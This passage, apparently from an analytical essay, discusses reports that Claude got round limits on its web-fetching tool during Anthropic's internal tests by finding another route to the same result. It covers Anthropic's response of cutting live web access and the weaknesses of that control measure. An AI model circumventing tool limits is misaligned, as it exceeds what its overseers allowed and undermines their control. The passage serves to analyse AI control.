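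*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic then cut live web access for its internal evaluations. *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту* (Sizov, 2026) reports that the cut will last until the company is confident it can control its agents, and that Anthropic considers its alignment training not yet sufficient for skills such as searching the web and using a computer.

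By analogy, training biased exploration by making unwanted actions less likely, and Anthropic responded with a constraint that removed a whole class of actions. Anthropic does not describe the decision in these terms. The link-shortening case shows why the class has to be broad. Limits on the fetching tool blocked some requests, but Claude found another route to the same result, which removing the live connection would also have blocked.

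Removing the connection can also fail, and a single error may then expose every action at once, as the configuration error did in the security tests. Removal also doesn't show how the agent will behave once the connection is restored. Like the spacecraft agents that trained behind a filter, a model that never has live access in its evaluations may behave well there only because it has no opportunity to misbehave.
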